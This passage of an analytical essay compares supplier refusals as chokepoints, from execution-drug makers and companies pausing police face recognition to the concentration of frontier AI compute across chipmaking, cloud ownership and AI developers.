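Drug shortages delayed executions in more states than they stopped them. South Carolina and Louisiana both went without executions for well over a decade, and Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year* attributes the gaps to a lack of drugs. Louisiana resumed with nitrogen in 2025. South Carolina carried out seven executions between February 2024 and May 2026, and only three were shootings, so it had evidently found drugs again.

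A 2016 list in Scientific American gives some idea of how long such delays last. It included eleven states, besides those that Pfizer's ban affected most, where drug scarcity was an obstacle to executions. Seven of them (Alabama, Arizona, Indiana, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and Tennessee) executed someone between the two dates above. Delaware has since abolished the death penalty, Wyoming has nobody on death row, and Arkansas resumed executions in 2017 but has not carried any out lately. Kentucky's last execution was in 2008, before the shortage began.

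Texas, Georgia, Missouri and Oklahoma mainly switched drugs or suppliers and continued executions, though lawsuits caused interruptions in some of these states. Alabama now has two methods to fall back on. Davis Vanguard's *American Juries Continue to Reject Death Penalty as States Expand Secrecy* (2026) reports that a federal court barred the state from using nitrogen on Jeffery Lee in June 2026. Alabama executed him by lethal injection three months later.

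### Executions from 2009 to 2026

The yearly counts below come from the Death Penalty Information Center, a non-profit that takes no position on the death penalty but criticises how states apply it. The figures for new death sentences up to 2022 come from its 2024 edition.

| Year | Executions | New death sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 52 | 118 |
| 2010 | 46 | 114 |
| 2011 | 43 | 85 |
| 2012 | 43 | 82 |
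| 2013 | 39 | 83 |
| 2014 | 35 | 74 |
| 2015 | 28 | 49 |
| 2016 | 20 | 31 |
| 2017 | 23 | 39 |
| 2018 | 25 | 43 |
| 2019 | 22 | 34 |
| 2020 | 17 | 18 |
| 2021 | 11 | 18 |
| 2022 | 18 | 21 |
| 2023 | 24 | – |
| 2024 | 25 | – |
| 2025 | 47 | 23 |
| 2026 | 23 by 18 August | – |

The 2026 figure is from the Death Penalty Information Center's *Florida's Outlier Status* (2026). By 1 December the total had reached 40 executions, all by lethal injection.

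Executions fell only slightly after Hospira's exit, from 46 in the year before it to 43 in each of the two years after. States had executed only 37 people in 2008, when they could still buy thiopental normally. The steep fall came later, from 43 in 2012 to 20 in 2016, after Lundbeck and the European Union had restricted pentobarbital and while states were using up or discarding their stocks. This timing fits a shortage that took some years to reduce executions, but several other things were happening at the same time.

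Executions had been falling since 1999, when there were 98, and had almost halved by 2009 without any action by drug makers. Juries were also imposing fewer death sentences, down from a peak of 325 in 1986 to 31 in 2016. But as the ACLU points out, today's executions reflect decisions made decades ago. Ricardo Gonzalez, whom Florida executed on 1 December 2026, had taken part in a fatal robbery in 1992. The drop in sentencing after 2010 therefore can't explain much of the drop in executions by 2016, but the earlier decline from the 1980s and 1990s may explain some of it.

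The effect of litigation is harder to separate from that of the shortage. Florida and Oklahoma, two of the busiest states, had both halted executions by May 2016 because of legal battles. Some of these disputes would have arisen anyway, but a state that adopts an untested drug or buys from a secret pharmacy gives prisoners new grounds to sue. The drug makers' refusal is therefore partly responsible for the court delays. Governors' moratoria and abolition also reduced the number of states carrying out executions. Eleven states have abolished the death penalty in the last 20 years, including Virginia, which had carried out 113 executions. The pandemic probably contributed to the low number of executions in 2020 and 2021.

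Texas offers a rough check on how much the drug shortage mattered, because it kept finding drugs and said that Pfizer's ban would make no difference. The state averaged about 16 executions a year from its first modern execution in 1982 until May 2016, and about six a year in the following decade. If executions fell this far in a state with a supply, something other than the shortage must have caused much of the national decline. But one state is a poor control group, and Texas may have changed in ways that other states did not.

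A proper estimate of the shortage's effect would compare states that ran out of drugs with similar states that did not, before and after the shortage, and would account for court rulings and changes of governor. The national totals give only a sense of scale. There were 26 fewer executions in 2016 than in 2010, and most of the other influences also lowered the number, so the shortage probably reduced executions by well under 26 a year, even at its most effective.

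The recent surge in executions is political, and mostly due to Florida. The state executed one person in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 21 by 1 December 2026 (Fischer and Boone, *Florida carries out 21st execution in a record-setting year for the state*, 2026). Outside Florida there were 24 executions in 2024, 28 in 2025 and 19 in the first eleven months of 2026. In the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI Year End Report 2025* (2025), Robin Maher, who now directs the Center, blamed Florida's governor for the rise. In Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026), she also pointed to encouragement from the Trump administration.

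Florida's governor could raise executions from one to 19 in a year only because the state had the drugs, even though Pfizer's ban was supposed to affect it. Perry (2026) reports in *Florida executes the 40th person on death row* that the state has carried out 40 executions since January 2025. The United States executed 47 people in 2025, one more than in the year before Hospira left the market. Without the refusals there might have been slightly more, since the five executions that Ohio postponed would have added about a tenth. But the makers' refusal no longer seems to be much of an obstacle for a state whose leaders are determined to execute people.

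### Scoring the case

The five conditions for a chokepoint give a different result depending on the date.

| Condition | January 2011 | From about 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Few sellers | Met: one US maker of thiopental and one of injectable pentobarbital | Not met: a single willing pharmacy could supply a state |
| No good substitute | Not met: Oklahoma had already switched drugs | Not met: other drugs, nitrogen, shooting |
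| Slow entry | Partly met: no other US company made thiopental | Not met: compounding pharmacies could mix the drugs |
| Control after sale | Not met by Hospira | Partly met: strict contracts, but secrecy laws hide who breaks them |
| Refusing costs little | Not met by Hospira, which lost the whole product | Met |

Hospira thus had a monopoly on thiopental but only a weak chokepoint over executions. The chokepoint was strongest between about 2011 and 2016, when makers of several substitutes were also refusing to supply executions, European governments controlled exports, and many states had not yet arranged a secret supply. One firm's share of one drug mattered less than whether the refusals covered everything a state could quickly use instead.

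Drug makers have refused to supply executions for over a decade because they lose little by refusing and can punish distributors who resell. Neither advantage works against a pharmacy that never needed their product. To stop states from getting drugs from such pharmacies, someone would have had to persuade thousands of them, whose names the states could keep secret, or change the law in the states that wanted the drugs.

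## Police face recognition: three well-known sellers leave a crowded market

States looking for execution drugs had few makers to buy from, whereas American police in 2020 could buy face recognition from dozens of firms. Police mostly use it to identify people in photographs. An officer submits an image, often a still from a security camera, and the software compares it with a database of mugshots or driving-licence photos and returns the likeliest matches. CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* cites a 2016 Georgetown University study that found one in four state or local police departments had access to such a system.

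After Minneapolis police killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, in May 2020, protests spread across the country. Researchers had already shown that some face-analysis software made more mistakes on darker skin. Within four days in June, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would either stop selling face recognition to the police or not start.

### Three different promises

IBM's promise was the broadest. On 8 June its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software", in a letter reproduced in the blog post *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*. The promise covered every customer, but the words "general purpose" left room for custom systems. Wilding reports in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office in 2023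 for a platform that will let immigration and police officers match a face against a database of photos. In September 2020 IBM had said that this was the type of face recognition most likely to serve mass surveillance. It replied to critics that the contract is consistent with its promise and that the platform cannot process video, which picking faces out of a crowd would normally require. By then Krishna's letter was gone from IBM's website, apparently since early 2022, according to TechSpot.

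Amazon made a more limited promise in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, which suspended police use of its cloud face-recognition service. Amazon said it hoped the year would give Congress time to pass rules, and it let groups that rescue trafficking victims keep using the service. In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice, as Reuters reported in *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021).

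The moratorium still appears in the May 2026 service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, but it is narrower than the announcement sounded. It applies only when police departments use the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and it exempts searches for missing persons. A neighbouring clause sets conditions, such as staff training and public disclosure, for "law enforcement agencies" that use the same feature in criminal investigations. This clause may be left over from before 2020, or it may mean that agencies other than police departments can still use the feature.

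Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell face recognition to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". He also said it didn't currently supply any, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). So Microsoft gave up only possible future sales.

Microsoft has since tightened its rules. In 2022 it began requiring new customers to apply for access to its face recognition (*Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*). In May 2024 it barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, for face recognition (PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition*). It also barred police anywhere in the world from using that service to identify people in real time through body-worn or dashboard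 cameras. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reports that the company had already turned down a Californian police department that wanted to identify people this way. In 2026 Microsoft still required customers of its face service to confirm that it would not be used by or for a US police department.

None of the three companies made clear in June 2020 whether its promise covered federal agencies. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, pointed this out in *What Comes After Big Tech’s Halt in Facial Recognition Sales?* POGO had found in 2018 that Amazon was pitching Rekognition to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and documents obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union showed Microsoft trying to sell its software to the Drug Enforcement Administration. Amazon's current wording doesn't obviously protect immigrants,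 because the moratorium applies to criminal investigations and deportation is a civil matter in American law.

### Fame and market share

The three companies were famous for their AI, but they sold little of it to the police. The Tokyo company NEC and the European companies Idemia and Gemalto dominated US government contracts for face recognition, according to TRT World's *Microsoft joins Amazon, IBM in banning face-recognition sales to police*. Nick Ingelbrecht, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CNN that the three were innovators but "not very significant players in the product market". POGO called them three of the largest companies selling the software, which is true of their overall size, but that is a poor measure of their share of police sales.

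Clearview AI, Cognitec, Ayonix and iOmniscient told CNN that they would go on selling to police, and NEC said the same in a published statement. Ayonix, a smaller seller in the American market, had 60 to 70 police contracts, only some of them in the United States. Clearview had collected three billion images from the internet, and a New York Times investigation early in 2020 found that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had access to them. By June the Wall Street Journal put Clearview's active law enforcement accounts at 2,400, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*. At least some of these accounts were free trials, so the number of paying customers was lower.

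It is less clear how concentrated the market was. Gartner counted more than 80 vendors worldwide in 2019, but that included companies that only verify identity, for example by checking that a traveller matches his passport photo. If NEC, Idemia and Gemalto did dominate government contracts, the market was fairly concentrated despite its many sellers, but the companies that refused were not the dominant ones. Had those three refused instead, many departments would have had to replace systems they were using, though they would probably have done so before long because so many other sellers were willing.

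A police department may not have to replace its whole system when a supplier leaves. Some departments buy from intermediaries such as DataWorks Plus, which builds NEC's algorithms into its own products. A system that Michigan's state police used contained two algorithms, only one of them from NEC. If a developer refuses to supply such an intermediary, the intermediary can look for another developer while the police keep the same contract.

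The departing firms' products weren't clearly better than the ones that remained. NEC's algorithm was among the most accurate in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Microsoft had finished near the top in many categories in 2018, but Amazon had never let NIST test Rekognition. POGO and Biometric Update disagree about whether IBM had submitted its software. So a police department that could buy from NEC lost little when Amazon withdrew.

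### Whether police searches fell

The moratoria could not immediately cut supply by more than the refusers' share of it, and Microsoft had no share. Suppose, generously, that Amazon and IBM supplied five per cent of all police face searches. Searches would fall by five per cent if no other seller replaced theirs, but by only half a per cent if leakage was 90 per cent, meaning that other sellers replaced 90 per cent of the lost searches. Leakage was probably high, because a software company can take on another police department without building a factory.

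A drop that small would be hard to detect even with good national figures, and police departments can search faces without telling their own overseers. Milwaukee's police had no system of their own but sent photos to other agencies that did, which they first disclosed in April 2025. *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) reports that the acting chair of the city's Fire and Police Commission learned at a public meeting in February 2026 that the practice was continuing. Borrowing further weakens sellers' refusals, since one agency with a willing vendor can run searches for its neighbours.

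Federal agencies had even less reason to notice the moratoria. The FBI had built its own large system. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, said its identity-checking trials used no technology from the three companies. An official at the Department of Homeland Security, which also runs immigration enforcement, said the department had missions beyond law enforcement and that Congress had in many cases already required it to use biometric technology. These statements date from June 2020, so they don't show how much federal searching has grown since, but they make it unlikely that the moratoria reduced it.

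The moratoria may have had a larger effect by preventing future sales. Amazon and Microsoft had both pitched to federal agencies, and they might have sold face search cheaply alongside their other cloud services to departments that would not otherwise have bought it. The companies' small share in 2020 doesn't rule this out. Preventing those sales would have reduced use only to the extent that the departments did not buy from Clearview or NEC instead.

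### Buying time for a law

The best defence of the moratoria is that they could work without reducing supply. Amazon and Microsoft asked Congress for rules, and IBM vice president Christopher Padilla urged it to pass the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act. When companies that could profit from a product say it needs regulation first, legislators may find it easier to act, and other sellers may be embarrassed to be in the business.

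Some signs of this appeared in 2020. On 25 June four members of Congress introduced a bill to suspend government use of face recognition, and Boston banned its agencies from using the technology. When Vice asked face recognition companies about their police customers, most did not reply, and none of the rest said they sold to American police. Cognitec told CNN that it had stopped offering a product that let officers identify suspects in the field, although the product was still on its website.

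But the federal law didn't come. In May 2021, MIT Technology Review's *We could see federal regulation on face recognition* (2021) suggested legislation might arrive within a week. AI Business (2021) noted the same month that Congress had passed no meaningful law in the year Amazon had given it. Microsoft promised to keep its ban until strong regulation was in place. The ban was still in force in 2026, so the company evidently does not think Congress has met that condition.

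It is also hard to credit the companies with local restrictions. San Francisco had banned the technology before the moratoria, and the protests after Floyd's death put pressure on companies and legislators at the same time. The companies may have followed a change in opinion more than they led it. Weeks before Amazon's initial one-year moratorium was due to expire, 40 advocacy groups wrote to its current and incoming chief executives to demand a permanent ban.

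Milwaukee shows how a police force can stop using face recognition without any seller refusing to supply it. Its police department was working on a contract with a vendor when opponents filled the commission's meeting on 5 February 2026 and testified for more than three hours. Commissioners discussed ordering the police chief to stop, and one mentioned the cost of settlements in other cities. (Detroit had paid $300,000 over one wrongful arrest.) The next day the department banned all use of face recognition, including searches by other agencies on its behalf. *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the county sheriff has also stopped using or exploring it. When the buyer gives up the technology, there is no lost supply for other vendors to replace. But this is only one city, and its police could reverse the ban because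 it is voluntary.

Smith himself warned in 2020 that if all the responsible companies gave up the market to those "not prepared to take a stand", the result might not serve Black Americans. Whether this worse-actor argument holds here depends on who got the business. NEC had better published test results than Amazon, and NIST found no detectable demographic bias in one of NEC's algorithms. But Clearview searched billions of photos that people had posted online for other purposes, which is arguably a much greater intrusion than searching mugshots.

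### Why three refusals made no chokepoint

The companies clearly failed the first two of the five conditions for a chokepoint. Dozens of other firms sold face recognition, and several of their products worked at least as well. Entry was fairly easy too. Clearview became a large supplier using images it took from the open internet, and Ayonix's chief executive said that most of the industry trained its software with TensorFlow, Google's free toolkit. He was disparaging his competitors, but if he was even partly right, a company could withdraw its finished product and its rivals could still use tools that large technology companies had already published.

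Amazon runs Rekognition on its own servers, so in principle it can cut off a customer, which Hospira could not do once a wholesaler had its thiopental. But to do that, Amazon has to know what the customer is doing. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after St. Louis police ran a face search on a blurred image from an assault in December 2020, six months into the moratorium. In a 2026 amended complaint, he alleges that the search used Rekognition. AWS replied that its terms forbid such use, but that it does not look at customers' content without their agreement. It said it therefore doesn't know what the police did (Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*). No court has ruled on the allegation.

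The Guardian found that an Israeli military department had uploaded about 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to use Rekognition. AWS gave a similar answer, saying that it had no visibility into customers' workloads. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon’s facial recognition safeguards face questions over Israeli military surveillance*, the department had told Amazon that it planned a face recognition project. The findings suggest that a company that sells access through its own servers can enforce a restriction only if it is willing to check what customers do. They don't establish that Amazon broke its own policies, and the police moratorium doesn't cover armies.

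The last condition, that refusing costs the seller little, held for the companies that left but not for those that stayed. Ingelbrecht called face recognition the smaller vendors' "bread and butter". Pfizer could also refuse at little cost, but its refusal could hurt states because they wanted its drugs. Microsoft had no police customers to lose, so its refusal could hardly hurt the police.

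## Who holds the compute behind frontier models

Microsoft and Amazon were minor sellers of face recognition to the police. But they are among the world's four largest owners of AI chips, along with Google and Meta, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much compute exists and who has it. If either company refused to supply compute, it could therefore have far more effect than its refusal to sell face recognition to the police did in 2020, provided that few firms hold the compute behind frontier models. Premises 1 and 2 of the argument from concentration imply that this is so: training a frontier model takes a very large amount of compute, and few firms have that much.

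Premise 1 is well supported. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used in notable training runs grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every six months. Computing power per dollar took two years or more to double, so most of the growth came from developers spending more.

Still, one training run takes up only part of a leading developer's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a developer with the equivalent of a million H100s (an Nvidia chip launched in 2022) could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. That is a few tens of thousands of chips per run, though GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current runs are larger. OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments, not final training runs. A firm that wants to train one strong model therefore needs much less compute than the leaders have, especially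 if it already knows which experiments worked.

### Lithography, fabrication and design

How well premise 2 holds depends on the layer of the supply chain. A chip starts as a design, usually Nvidia's. A factory called a foundry then uses lithography machines to print the circuits on silicon. The designer sells the finished chips to data-centre owners, who use them or rent them out.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so a foundry it refused would have nowhere else to buy one. A competitor would take a long time to appear, since the technology took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues note that older machines might produce high-end chips, but much less efficiently. Foundries would keep the machines they already had, so a refusal would mainly limit how fast they could expand.

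In 2020, the Taiwanese company TSMC did about 90 per cent of the contract manufacturing of more advanced chips (10 nanometres and below), and Samsung did the rest. These shares are old, but more recent evidence also suggests that production is concentrated in Taiwan. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that firms there package almost all advanced AI chips. TSMC could refuse to make chips for a designer such as Nvidia, which would then have to compete for whatever capacity Samsung could spare.

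Chip design is less concentrated than the usual figure implies. Sastry and colleagues give Nvidia over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, the type of chip it sells, but this excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. To compare different designs, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). This was around two-thirds of the world total of about 20 million.

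The share also depends on what the chips are used for. By mid-2026 Nvidia's two newest families, Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, provided half of the world's peak computing power. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports from Epoch's data that they provided about 73 per cent of the estimated capacity for running AI agents, a task that depends heavily on memory. The 73 per cent figure is more theoretical. In a check on one model, Kimi K3, the top Blackwell system produced only about half the calculated output.

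Nvidia could refuse to sell chips to any data-centre owner. Microsoft, Meta and Oracle would suffer most because they rely mainly on Nvidia, and Google would suffer least because its own chips, TPUs, make up almost four-fifths of its capacity. A developer that lost access to Nvidia's chips might rent Google's or Amazon's instead. Anthropic already rents such chips, and Amazon's Trainium2 plausibly accounted for more than half of the power capacity Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

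A company refused new chips would keep its existing ones, which don't expire as execution drugs do, but its share of the world's compute would shrink quickly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continued, the company would lose 70 per cent of its share within a year. A refusal by a chip designer would take effect faster than one by ASML, which would affect the foundries before it affected chip buyers.

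### Who owns the finished chips

In the fourth quarter of 2025, the five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the compute that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. An earlier version of the estimate, announced in Epoch AI's newsletter, also showed their share rising, from roughly 60 per cent to about two-thirds.

These figures are estimates because the owners don't publish inventories. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mostly from its revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers. To divide Nvidia's chips, Epoch's *Methodology* uses Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, analysts' estimates of each customer's share, and the customers' capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta at about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If Meta's share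 had stayed the same in 2025, the share of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen while Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch found this implausible and raised its estimate for Meta to about 13 per cent.

The owners' capacities below are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google at around 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world total. The shares assume a total of 20 million.

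| Owner | Capacity | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% | 289 |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | about 2.3 | 11.5% | 132 |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% | 25 |
| All five | about 14.3 | 71% | 1,227 |

The last column gives the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that adds up the squares of the owners' percentage shares, which gives large owners extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal owners score 1,000. Nobody has a full list of who owns the remaining 29 per cent. Those owners add almost nothing if they are all tiny, and at most 145 if none is larger than Oracle. The index is therefore between about 1,230 and 1,370, roughly what seven or eight equal owners would score.

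The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, and ownership of compute falls well short of that. Earlier layers of the supply chain are far above it. EUV lithography scores 10,000, chip fabrication scores 8,200 based on TSMC and Samsung's shares in 2020, and chip design scores at least about 4,600 from Nvidia and Google's TPUs alone. Premise 2 is therefore strongest for the firms furthest from the finished model.

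Developers can rent less of this compute than the table suggests. Meta has no cloud business, so its chips weren't available to rent, and Google says that only about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division. However, developers can also rent from specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave. The figures don't capture every legal arrangement, and Epoch AI notes that outside investors own part of some data centres that it assigns to a technology company.

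### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the table of owners because their cloud partners own virtually all the compute they use. Epoch therefore estimates compute use separately from ownership. Its September 2026 figures are for December 2025, again in millions of H100-equivalents, and cover research, training and inference.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Source of the chips |
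|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own data centres |

OpenAI's figure is among the better supported. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch estimated the number of chips from this capacity, using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling and the power each type of server draws. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending, gave 1.64 million chips.

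Anthropic's figure is less certain because it starts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to understate that capacity, and Epoch widened the interval to allow for possible bias. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, which suggests that the memo didn't understate Anthropic's capacity by much, if at all.

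The five developers' medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's compute depends on how many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were already running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives 16 million if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two, which makes the share 38 or 51 per cent. In May, Epoch concluded that the five developers probably used less than half. The September figures still support this if installation takes one quarter, but put the share slightly above half if it takes two.

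Perhaps half or more of the world's AI compute is outside the five best-equipped frontier developers. Some of it runs recommendation systems, such as Instagram's, and some runs open-weight models or belongs to smaller developers. Not all of it would suit a large training run, which needs chips in one place with fast connections. But if all five developers stopped training, a shortage of chips alone would not prevent somebody else from starting.

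This may change soon. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20 per cent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20 per cent and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 80 per cent within five years. Their spending is growing quickly. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

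The division between companies that own compute and those that rent it is also changing. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from the company now called SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI had about 550,000 H100-equivalents in its two main data centres at the end of 2025, so it was renting much of its capacity to a competitor, though it was also building more. Anthropic also planned to buy many TPUs. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, writes that "the labs are becoming hyperscalers". If so, the developers will eventually be able to withhold chips as well as models.

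### How much China can make for itself

If American companies refused to train models or rent out chips, Chinese companies would be the most likely to carry on. Estimates of their capacity are all low, but they measure different things. According to Epoch's ownership data, Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. That is about a million H100-equivalents, roughly as much as Anthropic used. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. One estimate that Epoch cites puts smuggling in 2024 at over 100,000 chips, which would add only about half a percentage point to China's share.

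In October 2026 Epoch published a different estimate of where new compute had gone since 2022, based largely on customs records. The United States had received about 72 per cent over the whole period and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China had received 18 per cent of the chips but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, because its chips were weaker, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. The change of method may explain why China's share is almost twice the earlier one. Counting sites exaggerates China's position much more. Chinese companies run 39 of the world's AI computing hubs and American companies run 87, according to an Oxford University report described in GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*.

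Foreign suppliers may have provided most of the Chinese compute in these figures, so domestic production matters more in the long run. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and uses the figures to argue for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in showing that Chinese chip makers cannot easily replace foreign suppliers. However, Epoch does not sell competing AI models, and it also found that China's share of compute had been falling.

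The likely causes are in the layers where China depends on foreign equipment. ASML does not ship EUV machines to China. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that at China's main foundry, SMIC, only 26 per cent of 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC. SMIC would have to make about three and a half times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of working ones. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which holds data close to the processor. Heffernan thinks China can compensate by linking more chips together and powering them with its plentiful electricity, but China would still need enough chips to do this.

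Chinese developers' records suggest that they have relied on Nvidia too. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* looked at the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026. Zhipu (Z.ai) was the only notable developer that had disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Others may have used them without saying so, as press reports claim DeepSeek did. Huawei has now overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new computing power, at least on paper, so refusals by Nvidia will probably matter less to Chinese developers each year.

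### How many firms can train a frontier model

The number of frontier developers depends on where the cutoff is set, because capability and compute both vary by degree. If only the very best models count, the number is two or three. In a May 2026 article, Epoch named Anthropic and OpenAI as the leaders in demand for coding and agent work, with Google DeepMind behind them but still in contention.

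Five companies, all American, met a compute threshold of half a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That threshold is arbitrary, and only three companies qualify if it is raised to one million. Meta misses the higher threshold by 4,000 on the median estimate, a gap far smaller than the estimate's possible error of several hundred thousand.

Including models slightly weaker than the best roughly doubles the count. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) names Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek among the Chinese developers whose models rank highly. In March 2026, ByteDance had the top Chinese model on Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. It scored 1,464, and the best American model scored 1,503. If Arena's scores work like chess ratings, a 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. Heffernan gives the gap as 2.7 per cent,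 but a percentage means little on a scale with no natural zero.

That makes about ten developers, which fits Amodei's description of "a sizable number of actors". But a model that users rate highly may not match the leaders' models at everything. A joint US-UK assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was significantly weaker than the latest American frontier models at cyber tasks. Fewer than ten developers may therefore be at the frontier for producing working exploits, though certainly more than ten supply chatbots.

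The count should also include firms that could enter frontier training. Microsoft and Amazon each own more compute than OpenAI uses, and both have teams that work on large models. They would need to take chips away from paying customers and might lack the right researchers, but they wouldn't have to build a supply chain first. A newcomer with no chips would have to find them in a market where demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). A few very large companies could therefore enter frontier training quickly, but for other firms entry is much slower than it is in face recognition.

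### Why chips are easier to withhold than models

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why governments could use compute to control AI, and most of them apply to companies as well.

*Detectability.* A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, and large data centres can cover several football fields, though some could still be hidden underground or inside other industrial sites. A satellite photo of a data centre doesn't show what is running there. To find that out, the owner would have to examine its tenants' work, which raises the privacy problem Amazon cited when it said it did not look at how police used Rekognition.

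Compute is excludable because whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip that one developer is using is also unavailable to everyone else.

Compute can be quantified in a way that talent cannot. One can count chips and look up their speed and memory, which makes it possible to set a limit and check whether a developer has exceeded it.

The early layers of the supply chain have few firms and cannot expand quickly, so their supply elasticity in the leakage formula is low. If TSMC withdrew, for years the other foundries could replace only a small part of its output.

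In Sastry and colleagues' comparison, a trained model shares only one of these strengths, a highly concentrated supply. They rate its excludability as medium and consider it hard to detect and quantify. A developer can exclude people only while every copy of the weights is on computers it controls, so it loses control if the weights are published or stolen. Their paper compares algorithms with RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Laws and contracts can discourage copying but rarely prevent it, especially abroad.

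Chip owners can do little to stop someone from running a copied model, because one copy may need only a few dozen chips, and one copy is enough for a person who wants a single exploit. Serving millions of customers takes thousands of chips, so chip owners could still prevent a stolen model from becoming a large business.

### Who is in Hospira's position

Hospira was the only American maker of an execution drug that the states could not make themselves. Foundries depend on ASML in a similar way, as do chip designers on TSMC and, to a lesser extent, data-centre owners on Nvidia. Nvidia also shares Hospira's main weakness, since it has little control over its chips after selling them, as the smuggling shows.

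In practice, there are fewer cloud owners than their shares of compute suggest, and they keep control of the chips. Amazon and Google supplied most of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. If both had ended their contracts, Anthropic would have needed perhaps a million H100-equivalents from other suppliers, over three times the capacity of Colossus 1. If only one had, the other might have replaced some of the lost compute. Anthropic has since added CoreWeave and SpaceXAI as suppliers, which makes it harder to cut off.

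A developer that rents its chips has much less power over its competitors. Anthropic can stop training and refuse to sell its models, but Amazon and Google own the chips and could rent them to others. Anthropic's position is closer to Amazon's in police face recognition, where Amazon could withdraw its own product but could not withhold what competitors needed to make theirs. Google is the exception among the developers because it designs chips, owns a quarter of the world's compute and trains frontier models. It could keep both a model and a lot of compute off the market.

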